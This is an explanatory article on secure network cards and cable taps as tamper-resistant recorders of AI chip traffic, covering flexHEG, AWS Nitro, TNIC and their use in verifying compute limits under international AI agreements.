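# Secure network interface controllers as independent observers of AI chip communication

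## How AI chips exchange data, and why an outside record is wanted

A network interface controller (NIC), or network card, sends and receives data over a network for a server or chip. In a data centre for artificial intelligence (AI), NICs carry data between the specialised chips that train and run large models. A secure NIC would also keep a record of these transfers. Secret keys and physical safeguards in the card would stop the data centre's owner from altering the record unnoticed, so an outside party could check which chips exchanged which data without trusting the chips or their owner. The secure NIC is still a proposal, and the two main alternatives are separate devices that copy traffic off the cables and signed reports from the AI chips themselves.

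### Why one model occupies many chips

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts little by little. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights and was trained on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least eleven chips, and training also stores other data that takes up several times as much memory. A single chip would also be too slow, since 54 days of work for 16,000 chips would take one chip more than 2,300 years.

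Operators therefore divide the work in two ways at once. They split the model into pieces and put one on each chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls these pieces weight shards. Operators also run several copies of the split model in parallel, each on different training text.

Both divisions create traffic. After each batch of text, every copy of the model computes gradients, one number per weight, which show how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors. The copies must average their gradients before the next step, or their weights would diverge. For Llama 3, a full set of gradients at two bytes each is another 810 GB at every step, spread over the chips of each copy. Within one copy, the chips exchange activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. If the chips hold successive layers, activations travel forward from chip to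 chip and gradients travel back. If they hold slices of the same layer, they must combine partial results inside every layer, many times per step, and operators keep that exchange on their fastest links.

A trained model needs no gradients to answer questions, but its chips still pass activations to each other and may also pass on cached context. The model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reread everything for each new token. According to nacicankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek uses groups of four servers for reading and separate groups of eighteen for writing, so the cache has to cross the network between them. Shavit pointed out that using a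 model requires far less communication between chips than training it. This is generally true, but each of DeepSeek's larger groups still spreads one model over 144 chips, with eight chips per server.

Chips also read training data from storage and save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training. All of this is internal, or east-west, traffic. Edge, or north-south, traffic is far smaller and carries users' prompts, the model's answers and administrators' commands between the data centre and the outside world.

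### The path from one chip to another

Two kinds of network carry data between chips. The scale-up network consists of very fast short-range links inside a server, rack or pod (a group of racks). NVIDIA's version, NVLink, joins 72 chips in one rack in the company's NVL72 system. The scale-out network connects servers, racks and pods, and data reaches it through NICs. Petrie and Aarne describe NVL72 racks in which NICs connect by optical cable to this wider network, while a separate set of switches handles storage and internet traffic. Data that stays on NVLink never passes through a NIC, so a NIC cannot observe it, and this limit matters more as in-rack networks grow.

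Suppose a chip in one rack has to send 100 megabytes of gradients to a chip in another. The communication software gives the first chip's NIC the block's location in memory and its destination. The NIC reads the block over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a computer's main components, and cuts it into packets, each with a header containing the addressing information the network needs. InfiniBand, one of the two common network standards (the other is Ethernet), allows up to 4,096 bytes of content per packet, so the block becomes about 24,000 packets. If the operator has turned on encryption in the card, the NIC encrypts the packets at this stage. The packets then travel as light down a fibre to a switch, a device that reads each header and forwards the packet towards its destination, often through other switches. The second NIC checks the packets, decrypts them if necessary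 and writes their contents into the receiving chip's memory. At 100 GB per second, sending the block takes about a millisecond.

The first and last steps depend on direct memory access (DMA), the ability of a device to read or write memory without a processor copying the data. Without DMA to the AI chip, the block would have to pass through the server's main memory at each end. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* documents a direct path between the company's AI chips and other firms' devices, including network cards. The R stands for "remote", because the sending side can write data directly into the memory of a distant machine. DMA could also give a record-keeping card a second source of evidence, since the card could read a chip's memory as well as handle what the chip sends. Petrie and Aarne raise this possibility, but note that when they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing (a mode that shields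 a chip's data from the rest of the server) blocked such reads by other firms' devices.

An ordinary NIC uses fixed circuits, so its operator can change its settings but cannot give it a new kind of task. A programmable NIC also contains processors that run code on the traffic or in response to it. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 is a recent example. The company's slides at Hot Chips (2025), a chip-design conference, show a packet processor, encryption hardware and a sixteen-core processor for the algorithms that keep the network efficient. In principle, such a card could also run code that counts transfers or fingerprints them. The sixteen cores might not be able to fingerprint every byte, however, because at the card's full speed each would have to process more than 6 GB per second. A design might need dedicated circuits for this, or might fingerprint only a sample of the traffic.

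### How fast each link is

Published speeds are easy to misread. Network engineers count in bits and chip designers usually count in eight-bit bytes, so a ConnectX-8 card's 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) is the same speed as 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Some figures also combine a link's two directions, while others give the speed in one direction.

NVIDIA gives the H100's memory bandwidth, which reads and writes share, as 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). Petrie and Aarne round this to about 3. NVIDIA's figures for NVLink (900 GB/s) and PCIe (128 GB/s, or 64 GB/s each way) are the sum of both directions. NVIDIA lists the ConnectX-8's "maximum total bandwidth" as 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) but doesn't say whether this covers one direction or both. Network link speeds are conventionally given for one direction. If this one is too, the card could send 100 GB/s and receive 100 GB/s at the same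 time.

| Link | Published speed | What the figure counts | Time to move 80 GB one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip to its own memory | 3.35 TB/s | reads and writes together | 0.02 seconds |
| NVLink, per H100 chip | 900 GB/s | both directions, 450 GB/s each | 0.18 seconds |
| PCIe (fifth generation), per H100 chip | 128 GB/s | both directions, 64 GB/s each | 1.25 seconds |
| ConnectX-8 network card | 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s | probably one direction | 0.8 seconds |

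The last column shows how long each link would need to move the full contents of an H100's memory. The ConnectX-8 is faster than the H100's PCIe link because it is newer than the H100 and NVIDIA designed it for sixth-generation PCIe. An H100 could not use a ConnectX-8's full bandwidth, because its PCIe link carries only 64 GB/s each way.

NVLink is about four and a half times as fast as the NIC in each direction, so engineers use it for the constant exchanges within a layer and leave less frequent ones, such as averaging gradients between copies of the model, to the NICs.

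### What a Verifier would check

In writing on this subject, the Prover is the party that shows it is following a rule, and the Verifier is the party that checks. The Prover might be a company or a state with a large stock of AI chips, and the Verifier might be a regulator, a rival state or an international body. Shavit assumes the Prover is a "covert adversary", a party that might gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

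The rules could take many forms. Shavit's list of what a Verifier might establish includes the total computation used in a training run, the kind of data used, the share of training done by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and the finished model's scores on tests of its abilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, adds the number of chips in use, their location and the industry where a system is used.

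A record of traffic between chips would most directly help detect undeclared training runs and forbidden pooling of clusters. In the scheme that nacicankaya describes, the Prover declares what its chips are doing and the Verifier checks that the declarations account for all the observed traffic. A large secret run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The chips would exchange gradients at every step, and no declaration would account for that traffic. Parties to an agreement might also allow clusters up to a certain size but forbid their owners to join them into a larger one. Inspecting chips one by one would not reveal either violation, because the evidence of a joint effort is in what the chips send each other. As Petrie and Aarne observe, a chip in isolation may appear to be doing nothing but standard matrix multiplication.

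Data-centre operators already log much of this. Their scheduling software lists which job ran on which machines, and their switches count the data through each port. But the owner administers all these systems, so a dishonest owner could delete an entry, run a job outside the scheduler or produce a plausible log of some other job. Such cheating can continue even when it involves many people. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests they should have failed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise holds that AI developers' own reports do not replace outside verification.

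Giving the Verifier a copy of all the traffic would not work either, even if the Verifier could store it, because gradients, activations and checkpoints would reveal the Prover's most valuable secrets, and prompts would reveal its customers' secrets. A workable record has to come from something the Prover cannot secretly control, and it has to disclose very little.

### The parts of a trustworthy record

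A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from data of any length, and in practice only the same data will produce the same hash. Changing one weight in an 80 GB file gives a completely different hash. A card could therefore report the hash of a transfer without revealing the data transferred.

A digital signature shows which device produced a message. The device calculates the signature from the message and a private key that never leaves the device, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a card signs the hash of each transfer, nobody without the card's key can forge an entry in the record.

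Hashes can also serve as commitments. A party hands over a hash now, which binds it to the data it will reveal later. If the Prover sends the Verifier the hash of Tuesday's training log on Tuesday, and someone edits the log before an inspector asks for it in June, the edited version will not match the hash. But a commitment does not make the log true, because the Prover could write a false log on Tuesday and commit to that. It therefore matters a great deal what produces the record.

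Attestation addresses part of that problem. It means that a device uses a built-in key to sign a statement of what it is and what code it runs. For example, a network card might attest at start-up that it is running a particular version of its recording firmware (the low-level code that operates a device), and the Verifier would compare that version with the one it had approved.

Signatures and attestations are useless once an attacker has the private key, and the Prover has the hardware in its own building. Protection against physical interference comes in three grades. A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into, like a chip set in hard resin by its maker. A tamper-evident device shows visible signs of interference afterwards, like a container under a nuclear inspector's seal. A tamper-responsive device reacts to interference, for example by erasing its keys or disabling itself when a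 fine conducting mesh around the card is broken. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for checking what chips have done in the past, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. They argue that promises about future use need a tamper-responsive device, because a state that openly leaves an agreement does not care what an inspector would find.

### From memory snapshots to network hardware

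Shavit's 2023 proposal combined most of these parts but put them in the AI chip. Firmware on each chip would interrupt the work at random moments, copy the piece of the model then in memory and hash it. The moments have to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The chip would either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The Prover would keep the weights and a transcript of the training run containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Later, the Verifier would take the hash from a chip, demand the matching weights and test whether training according to the transcript would have produced them.

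Inspectors would visit only a sample of chips, since one incriminating snapshot is enough. Let *q* be the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the forbidden run and logged a snapshot of it within the inspection period. Inspectors who examine *n* chips miss all the evidence with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To catch the run with probability *p* they therefore need

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*).

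If an owner has 100,000 H100s, a run that occupies about 4,030 of them for a year uses 4.03% of the stock. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average and that an inspection period lasts 30 days, so a participating chip has about a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of holding at least one snapshot. That makes *q* about 0.038, and a 90% chance of detection takes roughly 60 inspections over the year. Smaller runs are much harder to find. For the same owner, Shavit gives a figure of 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

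Shavit did not expect remote attestation to hold against a determined owner, so the design includes physical visits. A well-resourced Prover with unlimited access to a chip can undermine both the chip's attestation and the mechanism that forces it to run approved firmware. But most such attacks damage the chip, and an inspector would have a good chance of noticing the damage.

The harder problems came from logging inside the AI chip itself. The Verifier would have to rely on the chipmaker to sign only firmware that logs honestly, and would have little reason to trust it if they suspected that it was colluding with the Prover. The firmware would have to identify which part of memory holds the weights. It would also have to distinguish AI training from climate modelling and other heavy computation, and because Shavit had no reliable way to do this, some chips would have to be exempt. Shavit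 suggested limiting the connections between exempt chips so that nobody could combine them for a large training run, but did not settle how a Verifier would confirm afterwards which chips an owner had connected.

Network hardware can address that last question more directly. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described flexHEG, in which a small auditable processor checks whether a chip's use follows certain rules. They identified the NIC as a promising place for this processor, partly because firms other than the AI chip's designer could modify or replace the card. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief of the same year lists tamper-detecting monitors that an operator could add to existing machines to measure communication between chips, with the caution that these monitors could not attest to the computation inside the chips. Network taps, which copy traffic without being either endpoint,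 place the monitoring farther from the chip.

In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which urged the United States to speed up work on verification technologies that would let parties that distrust each other reach agreements about AI. They were responding to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" frontier development. They were unsure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they wanted the tools to be ready.

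## The case for a secure network card on each chip's data path

Petrie and Aarne make the fullest argument for putting the observer in the network card. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned them to work out how an AI developer could prove claims about how it uses chips without revealing its work. They considered many components in and around an AI chip as places for the checking hardware, and preferred the network card only among those that third parties could modify. A checking processor inside the AI chip would have better access to the work and be harder to tamper with, but only the chip's designer could put it there.

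### The Guarantee Processor, the Secure Enclosure and the Interlock

Petrie and Aarne call the checking processor in flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) the Guarantee Processor. It signs a certificate with the result of each check, and the measurements behind the result stay on the device. If a rule limited each training run to 5,000 chips, the Verifier would receive a signed statement that a run had stayed within the limit, but not the model's weights, the training data or the exact number of chips used.

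The Guarantee Processor can be much simpler than the chip it checks, because it repeats only a sample of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it the power of one streaming multiprocessor, the unit that does the arithmetic in NVIDIA's chips. A Blackwell chip has 192 of these units, so the processor would have about half a percent of the chip's capacity. A processor of that size could have a fully public design, which auditors could compare with scans of randomly chosen devices. Changes to the rules would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as three out of five governments, so that no single government could use an update to cripple another's chips. Rivals would still have to trust the same processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes cable taps to avoid this requirement.

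The Secure Enclosure is the tamper-evident or tamper-responsive casing around this hardware. It might surround a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several chips or a whole rack. This choice determines which connections need encryption, because an owner can attach equipment to any wire that runs outside the enclosure.

The Interlock sits on the data path, so the chip's data has to pass through it. A Guarantee Processor plugged into a spare server slot could instead read the chip's memory by DMA. That would be simpler, but the replies would travel through several other components, and a skilled attacker might make one of them return harmless data in place of the real contents. An Interlock is harder to fool this way because it handles the traffic that the chips use. If an owner fed it false gradients, the receiving chip would get them too, and the training would suffer. An owner could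 still scramble the data before it reached the Interlock and unscramble it at the other end. The recorded content would then be meaningless, but the record would still show which chips communicated, when and how much. An Interlock can also block traffic, unlike a device that only listens.

### Why the network card suits the role

An Interlock could sit inside the AI chip, next to it, in its memory or in a separate component. The closer it sits to the chip's calculations, the more data it has to handle. An H100's PCIe link, the route to the NIC, carries less than a twentieth as much data as the chip's connection to its own memory. That smaller stream is also revealing, because a training run spread over thousands of chips has to exchange gradients between racks.

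Designers of the card need to know little about the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne argue that an Interlock can treat the chip as a black box because it handles only the chip's inputs and outputs. Shavit's logging scheme, by contrast, depended on firmware inside the chip that could find the weights in memory. One card design could in principle work with AI chips from several makers, as long as their servers accept it, and the makers would need to share fewer secrets.

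Depending less on the chip designer could also save years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all leading AI chips, and that the previous generation of chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted hardware ready by 2027, in time for the very large data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. Only hardware that fits existing servers could be ready close to 2027.

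Each of the other candidates has a drawback. NVIDIA's AI chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small management processors, some of them with access to everything in the chip, but NVIDIA owns the designs. A server's management module, which handles jobs such as power monitoring, often plugs in and would be easy to swap for a secure version. But it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could falsify its readings more easily. Memory makers are trying to put processors inside memory chips, which would be an excellent place to observe from, but the memory on sale when Petrie and Aarne wrote had little or no processing capacity.

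A secure network card may also be able to read data that a tap farther along the cable cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that chips may encrypt the data they exchange, which would make it unreadable to a tap. If the card does the encrypting, it handles the data in readable form first. It loses this advantage if the AI chip encrypts the data before handing it over, as the H100 can do in its confidential computing mode.

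The argument's weak point is that a NIC does not carry everything that enters the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe the ideal Interlock as the only way for data and instructions to enter, but NVLink traffic bypasses the NIC, as do the instructions that the server's own processor sends to the chip.

### Reprogramming a card or replacing it

The quickest way to get a secure NIC would be to install new firmware on cards that data centres already own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the flexHEG series, recommends studying whether processors in existing components are capable and secure enough to serve as Guarantee Processors after a firmware update.

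At least some network cards can run demanding new code. *FlexiNS* (2025) describes a new network stack, the layer that prepares, sends and receives data, for NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a programmable card already on the market. In a test that moved key-value caches, the stack achieved 1.3 times the throughput of a comparison system that left the work to the card's built-in hardware. The test shows only that new code on an existing card can keep up with one kind of AI traffic, because FlexiNS is not a security project and did not hash or sign a record of the traffic.

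Easy reprogramming is a weakness for a Verifier, because the owner could install different code just as easily. Secure boot addresses this by allowing a device to run only firmware signed by its maker, so the maker would have to write the recording firmware or agree to sign it. NVIDIA makes both the ConnectX and the BlueField cards, so using them this way would still depend on the cooperation of the leading designer of AI chips. Auditors would also find it harder to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip than on an open Guarantee Processor. Someone with physical access to the card might also bypass secure boot. Petrie and Aarne note that on devices without the right protections, a brief voltage disturbance at the exact moment of the signature check can make the device accept unsigned firmware.

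Replacing the card avoids relying on the old one's security. The new card would need circuits that encrypt 800 or preferably 1,600 Gb/s, a buffer from which the Guarantee Processor could read a small share of the passing data, and DMA access to the AI chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne propose an open design block that NIC makers could build into their own products. The makers would keep their fast networking circuits, and the block would control the encryption keys and read from the buffer.

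Some customers can already substitute another network card for NVIDIA's. Amazon and NVIDIA announced in March 2024, in *AWS and NVIDIA extend collaboration to advance generative AI innovation*, that Amazon's cloud would combine NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with Amazon's own network and security hardware. A year later, Petrie and Aarne cited Amazon's replacement of the NICs in its NVL72 racks as evidence that another firm's card could do the job. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300*, NVIDIA developed MGX, the modular design behind these racks, partly because some customers wanted a particular network card. But Amazon is a very large customer replacing cards in its own data centres. A treaty body would need the same cooperation from operators who may have custom network hardware that they don't want to change.

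### Amazon's Nitro cards as a precedent

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has built its security around such cards. In an AWS server, customers' programs run on the main board, while separate Nitro Cards with their own processors handle the network and storage connections. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how the main card, the Nitro Controller, protects the machine from the moment it starts. The Controller checks its own firmware in stages while a security chip on the main board holds the server's processors in reset. The chip releases them only after the Controller has checked their firmware too. If the Controller's own firmware has changed unexpectedly, start-up stops and the server goes out of service.

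Nitro Cards also encrypt traffic between servers. The keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, where, according to AWS, neither its staff nor its customers' programs can reach them. The customer's processor sends data to the card but never has access to the key. A secure NIC would need to keep its keys from the Prover in the same way.

The precedent extends to AI hardware. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists servers with NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips, and with Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, among those whose Nitro hardware encrypts traffic automatically. AWS claims that this encryption does not reduce network performance. It does not specify whether the encryption covers the direct memory-to-memory transfers that large training jobs use, which a Verifier would care about most.

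AWS (2025) also introduced controls that let customers require encryption throughout a private network. In the strict setting, AWS drops unencrypted traffic and puts new machines only on servers with compatible Nitro hardware, apart from a few permitted exceptions. A rule on which AI chips may communicate would work in much the same way, since the network cards would drop any traffic it forbids.

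But AWS designs the cards, writes and signs their firmware, and owns the buildings that house them. AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review in which NCC Group, a security firm, affirmed AWS's claims about Nitro. That review may well satisfy a bank that rents servers, but it would not satisfy a rival state that suspects AWS, or the government with power over AWS, of breaking an agreement. Nitro is good evidence that a card can isolate keys and enforce network rules at very large scale, but it doesn't show that a card can be trusted in the harder case where its owner is the suspect.

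### How the cards would form an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne describe how secure cards would set up a cluster using two kinds of encryption. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only the device's private key can decrypt it. This is slow, so the cards use it only to deliver session keys, which are temporary keys that both encrypt and decrypt data. Encryption with session keys is fast enough for gradients. It uses AES-GCM, a standard method that also adds a tag to the data so that any alteration can be detected.

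Suppose card A has to send data to cards B and C.

1. The operator declares a communication graph, which lists every device in the cluster by its unique ID and shows which devices may send to which.
2. The Guarantee Processor in card A reads the graph and makes a list of the devices to which it has to send, in this case B and C.
3. It obtains the public keys of B and C, either from an outside authority that approves the connection or from a table stored locally.
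4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts A's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with B's public key and another with C's, and sends each card its copy.
6. B and C recover the session key with their private keys. They can also check that A has permission to send to them.
7. B and C load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data, and the transfers can begin.

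Every other card does the same for its own outgoing data. A card D that is missing from the graph receives no keys, so it cannot decrypt A's traffic even if someone plugs it into the same switch. The protocol could therefore limit which chips work together without any change to the cables. For example, a 5,000-chip cap on training runs becomes a rule that no card may share its session key with a group larger than that.

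The choice in step 3 determines how much an outside party learns and controls. With central approval, each card requests permission from a governance system, which can set limits on time or bandwidth in its reply. If an agreement made this compulsory, the authority would have a list of every cluster before any work began. Central approval would also reduce slow public-key work in very large clusters. But the authority could halt a lawful project by refusing permission or going offline, and some governments would see that as a greater danger than cheating.

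A local table needs no outside connection, which suits data centres that keep their machines off the internet. NVIDIA already supports this method for checking the attestations of its own devices. The manufacturer would normally supply the table, but for rival states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors the manufacturing should publish its own, so that anyone can compare them. A table only confirms that a device is genuine, so any limit on cluster size would have to come from rules inside the cards. An owner might evade these rules by giving different cards different graphs, each within the limit, and linking the groups through a few shared members. A central authority could spot the overlap, but cards with local tables would have to compare graphs among themselves to find it.

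Neither method stops an owner from carrying data across the boundary after a card has decrypted it. Petrie and Aarne list "bridge devices", which combine supposedly separate clusters, among the likely attacks. A server in one cluster could pass gradients to a server in another over any fast connection that avoids the secure cards, so the limit on communication depends on how well those other routes are controlled.

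Another complication is that some of NVIDIA's switches can spare the chips some work by adding up gradients in transit, but only if they can read the data. Operators would have to give up this feature or turn the switches into flexHEG devices with their own keys and protection, which would add to the hardware that the Verifier has to trust.

The procedure uses one session key per sender, which saves a lot of work because AI chips often send the same data to many others. If all 1,000 cards in a cluster communicate with each other, the procedure needs 1,000 session keys. A separate key for every pair would require 499,500, and a sender would have to encrypt the same gradients again for each recipient. The weakness of using one key per sender is that B and C both hold A's key. An attacker who breaks into B can read everything A sends under that key, including messages meant only for C, and can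 send C forged data that appears to come from A.

This is serious for a traffic record, because one compromised card could put false entries under other cards' names. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of its earlier transmissions. C could then discover that A never sent the forged messages, but only at the next signature, and lost packets would complicate the comparison. The signature also wouldn't stop B from reading A's messages.

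### What encryption would cost, and a cheaper check

Encrypting all this traffic sounds expensive, so Petrie and Aarne estimate the work as a share of what an H100 can do. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The authentication tag takes about half as much work again, for a total of 75. For all of an H100's NVLink traffic, the share is

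900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 0.034,

or about 3%. The same sum for the chip's memory traffic, at 3,000 GB per second, gives about 11%. For PCIe they report about 0.5%. The formula printed beside that result repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the correct PCIe figure of 128 GB per second does give 0.5%.

These are order-of-magnitude figures. The H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second is its rate for matrix arithmetic on small integers, which its circuits do far more efficiently than encryption. If the chip had to do the encryption itself, encryption would take up more of its capacity than estimated. The estimate is encouraging for a network card, which would use dedicated circuits. AES-GCM suits such circuits because it can encrypt many blocks in parallel. It can also do most of the work before the data arrives, leaving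 a quick final step that adds almost no delay. The card must never use the same starting number twice with the same key, because an attacker could exploit the repetition to work out secret values.

For cards too slow to encrypt all traffic, Petrie and Aarne propose authenticating only some of it. When two cards connect, the sender privately gives the receiver a key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication tag, on average one in every *N*. The other blocks carry random bytes that look like a tag, so an attacker cannot tell which blocks are safe to alter. The receiver checks only a random selection of the genuine tags, which further reduces the work and prevents an attacker with a spare card from using that card to find out which alterations go unnoticed.

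The more blocks an attacker alters, the more likely the receiver is to detect it. If the receiver checks a fraction *f* of all blocks, an attacker who alters *k* blocks escapes with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Suppose one block in 100 has a genuine tag and the receiver checks half of these, so that *f* is 0.005. An attacker who alters one block escapes 99.5% of the time. One who alters 1,000 blocks escapes less than 1% of the time, and one who replaces an entire 100-megabyte transfer of about 24,000 packets has practically no chance of escaping. The scheme would therefore be good at detecting wholesale falsification of gradients, but it would give little protection to a short message, such as a report of how much computation a chip has done. Petrie and Aarne propose marking such messages as high priority and authenticating every one.

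The cryptographic circuits would probably have to run constantly, because an attacker who could detect when they switched on would know which blocks had real tags. For a similar reason, a card that found a bad tag would have to respond after an unpredictable delay. The larger drawback is that the data travels unencrypted. Any machine on the network could read it, so the cards could no longer limit a cluster by withholding keys.

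### A trusted network card built for cloud computing

The closest thing to a working secure NIC comes from research on distributed systems, in which several machines keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even if some of them malfunction or an attacker controls them. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trusted network card built for such systems in commercial clouds. The card addresses part of the problem that AI treaties pose, though it was not designed for them.

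A sender equivocates when it gives different receivers conflicting information. For example, a compromised machine might report an account balance of 100 to one partner and 50 to another. Each message looks valid on its own, and the partners discover the conflict only if they compare messages. A dishonest Prover could equivocate about its traffic by sending one set of gradients to another chip and a different set to the log.

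The card prevents this with secret keys and counters that the host computer cannot change. When software sends a message, the card uses a secret key to compute an authentication code from the message, the card's device ID and the next number from the counter, then raises the counter. The receiving card recomputes the code and accepts the message only if the codes match and the number is the one it expects next. If compromised software tries to send two versions of message 17, the card numbers the second version 18.

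The card numbers messages separately on each connection, so the software could in theory send a different message 17 on each one. To address a group, the software therefore has to ask the card for a single authenticated message and send everyone identical copies. Receivers that accept only such messages can forward them to each other and check that they came from the original sender. With these protections, a system needs only three machines, instead of four, to tolerate one that misbehaves. The numbering would also reveal deletions from a traffic record, because a log that jumped from 16 to 18 would be missing a message.

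Giantsidi and colleagues built the design on AMD cards with 100 Gb/s ports and reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). The security-critical part consists of 2,114 lines of hardware code. They compared this with systems that run inside a processor's protected mode, where the user has to trust about 2.3 million lines, most of them in the operating system. They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that in a mathematical model of the design, every message a card accepts came from a genuine card, and no message can be skipped, reordered or accepted twice. The proof does not show that the physical circuits follow the protocol correctly.

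The measured delays are large for an AI network. The card took 23 microseconds to authenticate a small message, including 16 to move data between the host and the card. This was at least twice as fast as the same operation in a processor's protected mode. But sending a message across the network took 3 to 20 times as long as on a similar card without authentication, which needed about 5 microseconds for small messages. The slowdown was greatest for large messages, because the card's authentication method must process each message from beginning to end. AES-GCM, which flexHEG would use, can process the parts of a message in parallel and should avoid much of this delay.

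The throughput figures are less direct because Giantsidi and colleagues did not have enough cards to run their four test applications on real hardware. They ran them on ordinary servers with pauses that imitated the card's delays. The applications achieved up to six times the throughput of versions that relied on protected processors. One of the four was a tamper-evident log, which is close to what a Verifier would want. It accepted about 158,000 entries per second, compared with 790,000 for a version without secure hardware. A ConnectX-8 at full speed could send more than 24 million packets per second, so the log could not record every packet. It could record every 100-megabyte transfer, which would take only 1,000 entries per second, although the card would still have to hash all the data.

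The design would also need to grow in other ways to serve an AI cluster. Each card could support up to 32 connections at a time, while a chip in one of DeepSeek's 144-chip groups has 136 possible partners outside its own server. The card's ports run at an eighth of the ConnectX-8's speed. The security assumptions would have to change too. Giantsidi and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the host computer and try to reprogram the card, but they trust the manufacturer, the supply chain and the card's physical packaging. In a dispute between states, the Prover would have the card in its own building for years and might have helped to make it.

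No one appears to have published a prototype of a secure NIC working in an AI cluster. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use. For a version based on network traffic, they suggest starting with an ordinary programmable NIC or an FPGA attached to a leading AI chip, and adding security and auditability later.

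## The case for separate recording devices on the cables

A Verifier could leave the network card unchanged and record the traffic on the cables with a separate device. This device would only have to record, whereas a network card has to be fast, affordable and ready on time, and its maker may have to give up some of this to secure the card against its own owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a similar conflict as its main argument for moving verification hardware out of the AI chip. The argument also applies to network cards, but less strongly, because they are simpler than AI chips and easier to replace.

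Recording hardware on the network could also be ready sooner than new features in AI chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest that hardware outside the AI chip, which they call "off-chip", might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. Like Petrie and Aarne, they expect new features in the chips to take several years to spread. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm what such a chip contained, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A recorder doesn't need leading-edge circuits, so rival states could make its chips together in an older factory. But Harack and colleagues also count reworked networking equipment as off-chip, so their argument favours network hardware over AI chips without settling whether the recorder should be a separate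 device. They also acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of installing such hardware at scale.

The case for a separate device comes mainly from Naci Cankaya (online as nacicankaya), who also led the work on fingerprinting a cluster's traffic. Operators could add a tap to an existing data centre regardless of who made its AI chips and network cards. Each side could also watch what enters and leaves the tap. If that works, rivals would not have to agree on a processor they both trust, as they would with flexHEG.

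### Passive and active taps

A passive tap is a splitter in an optical fibre. One common type is two fibres fused so that some light crosses from one to the other. In the designs that nacicankaya considers, 90 or 95% of the light continues to its destination and the rest goes to a recorder. Both beams carry the same data. The splitter contains no processor, adds almost no delay and cannot change the data passing through it, so the Prover need not worry that a hostile Verifier will use it to corrupt a training run. The main link loses some light, and not every link can tolerate the loss. Copper cables have no equivalent, because a tap on copper has to receive the electrical signal and digitise it.

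An active tap interrupts the cable, receives each packet and sends it on. It can therefore hold packets back and release them at fixed intervals, or overwrite parts of a header where someone might hide a message. But it adds delay, and if it fails, the link fails too. The Prover also has to consider that the tap could change the traffic it resends. To check for this, nacicankaya suggests that the Prover place its own splitters before and after the tap and compare the two streams.

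He favours active taps at the edge of the data centre and passive ones inside it. A language model takes roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so users would hardly notice a small extra delay at the edge. Inside, a delay could hold up thousands of chips waiting for each other's gradients.

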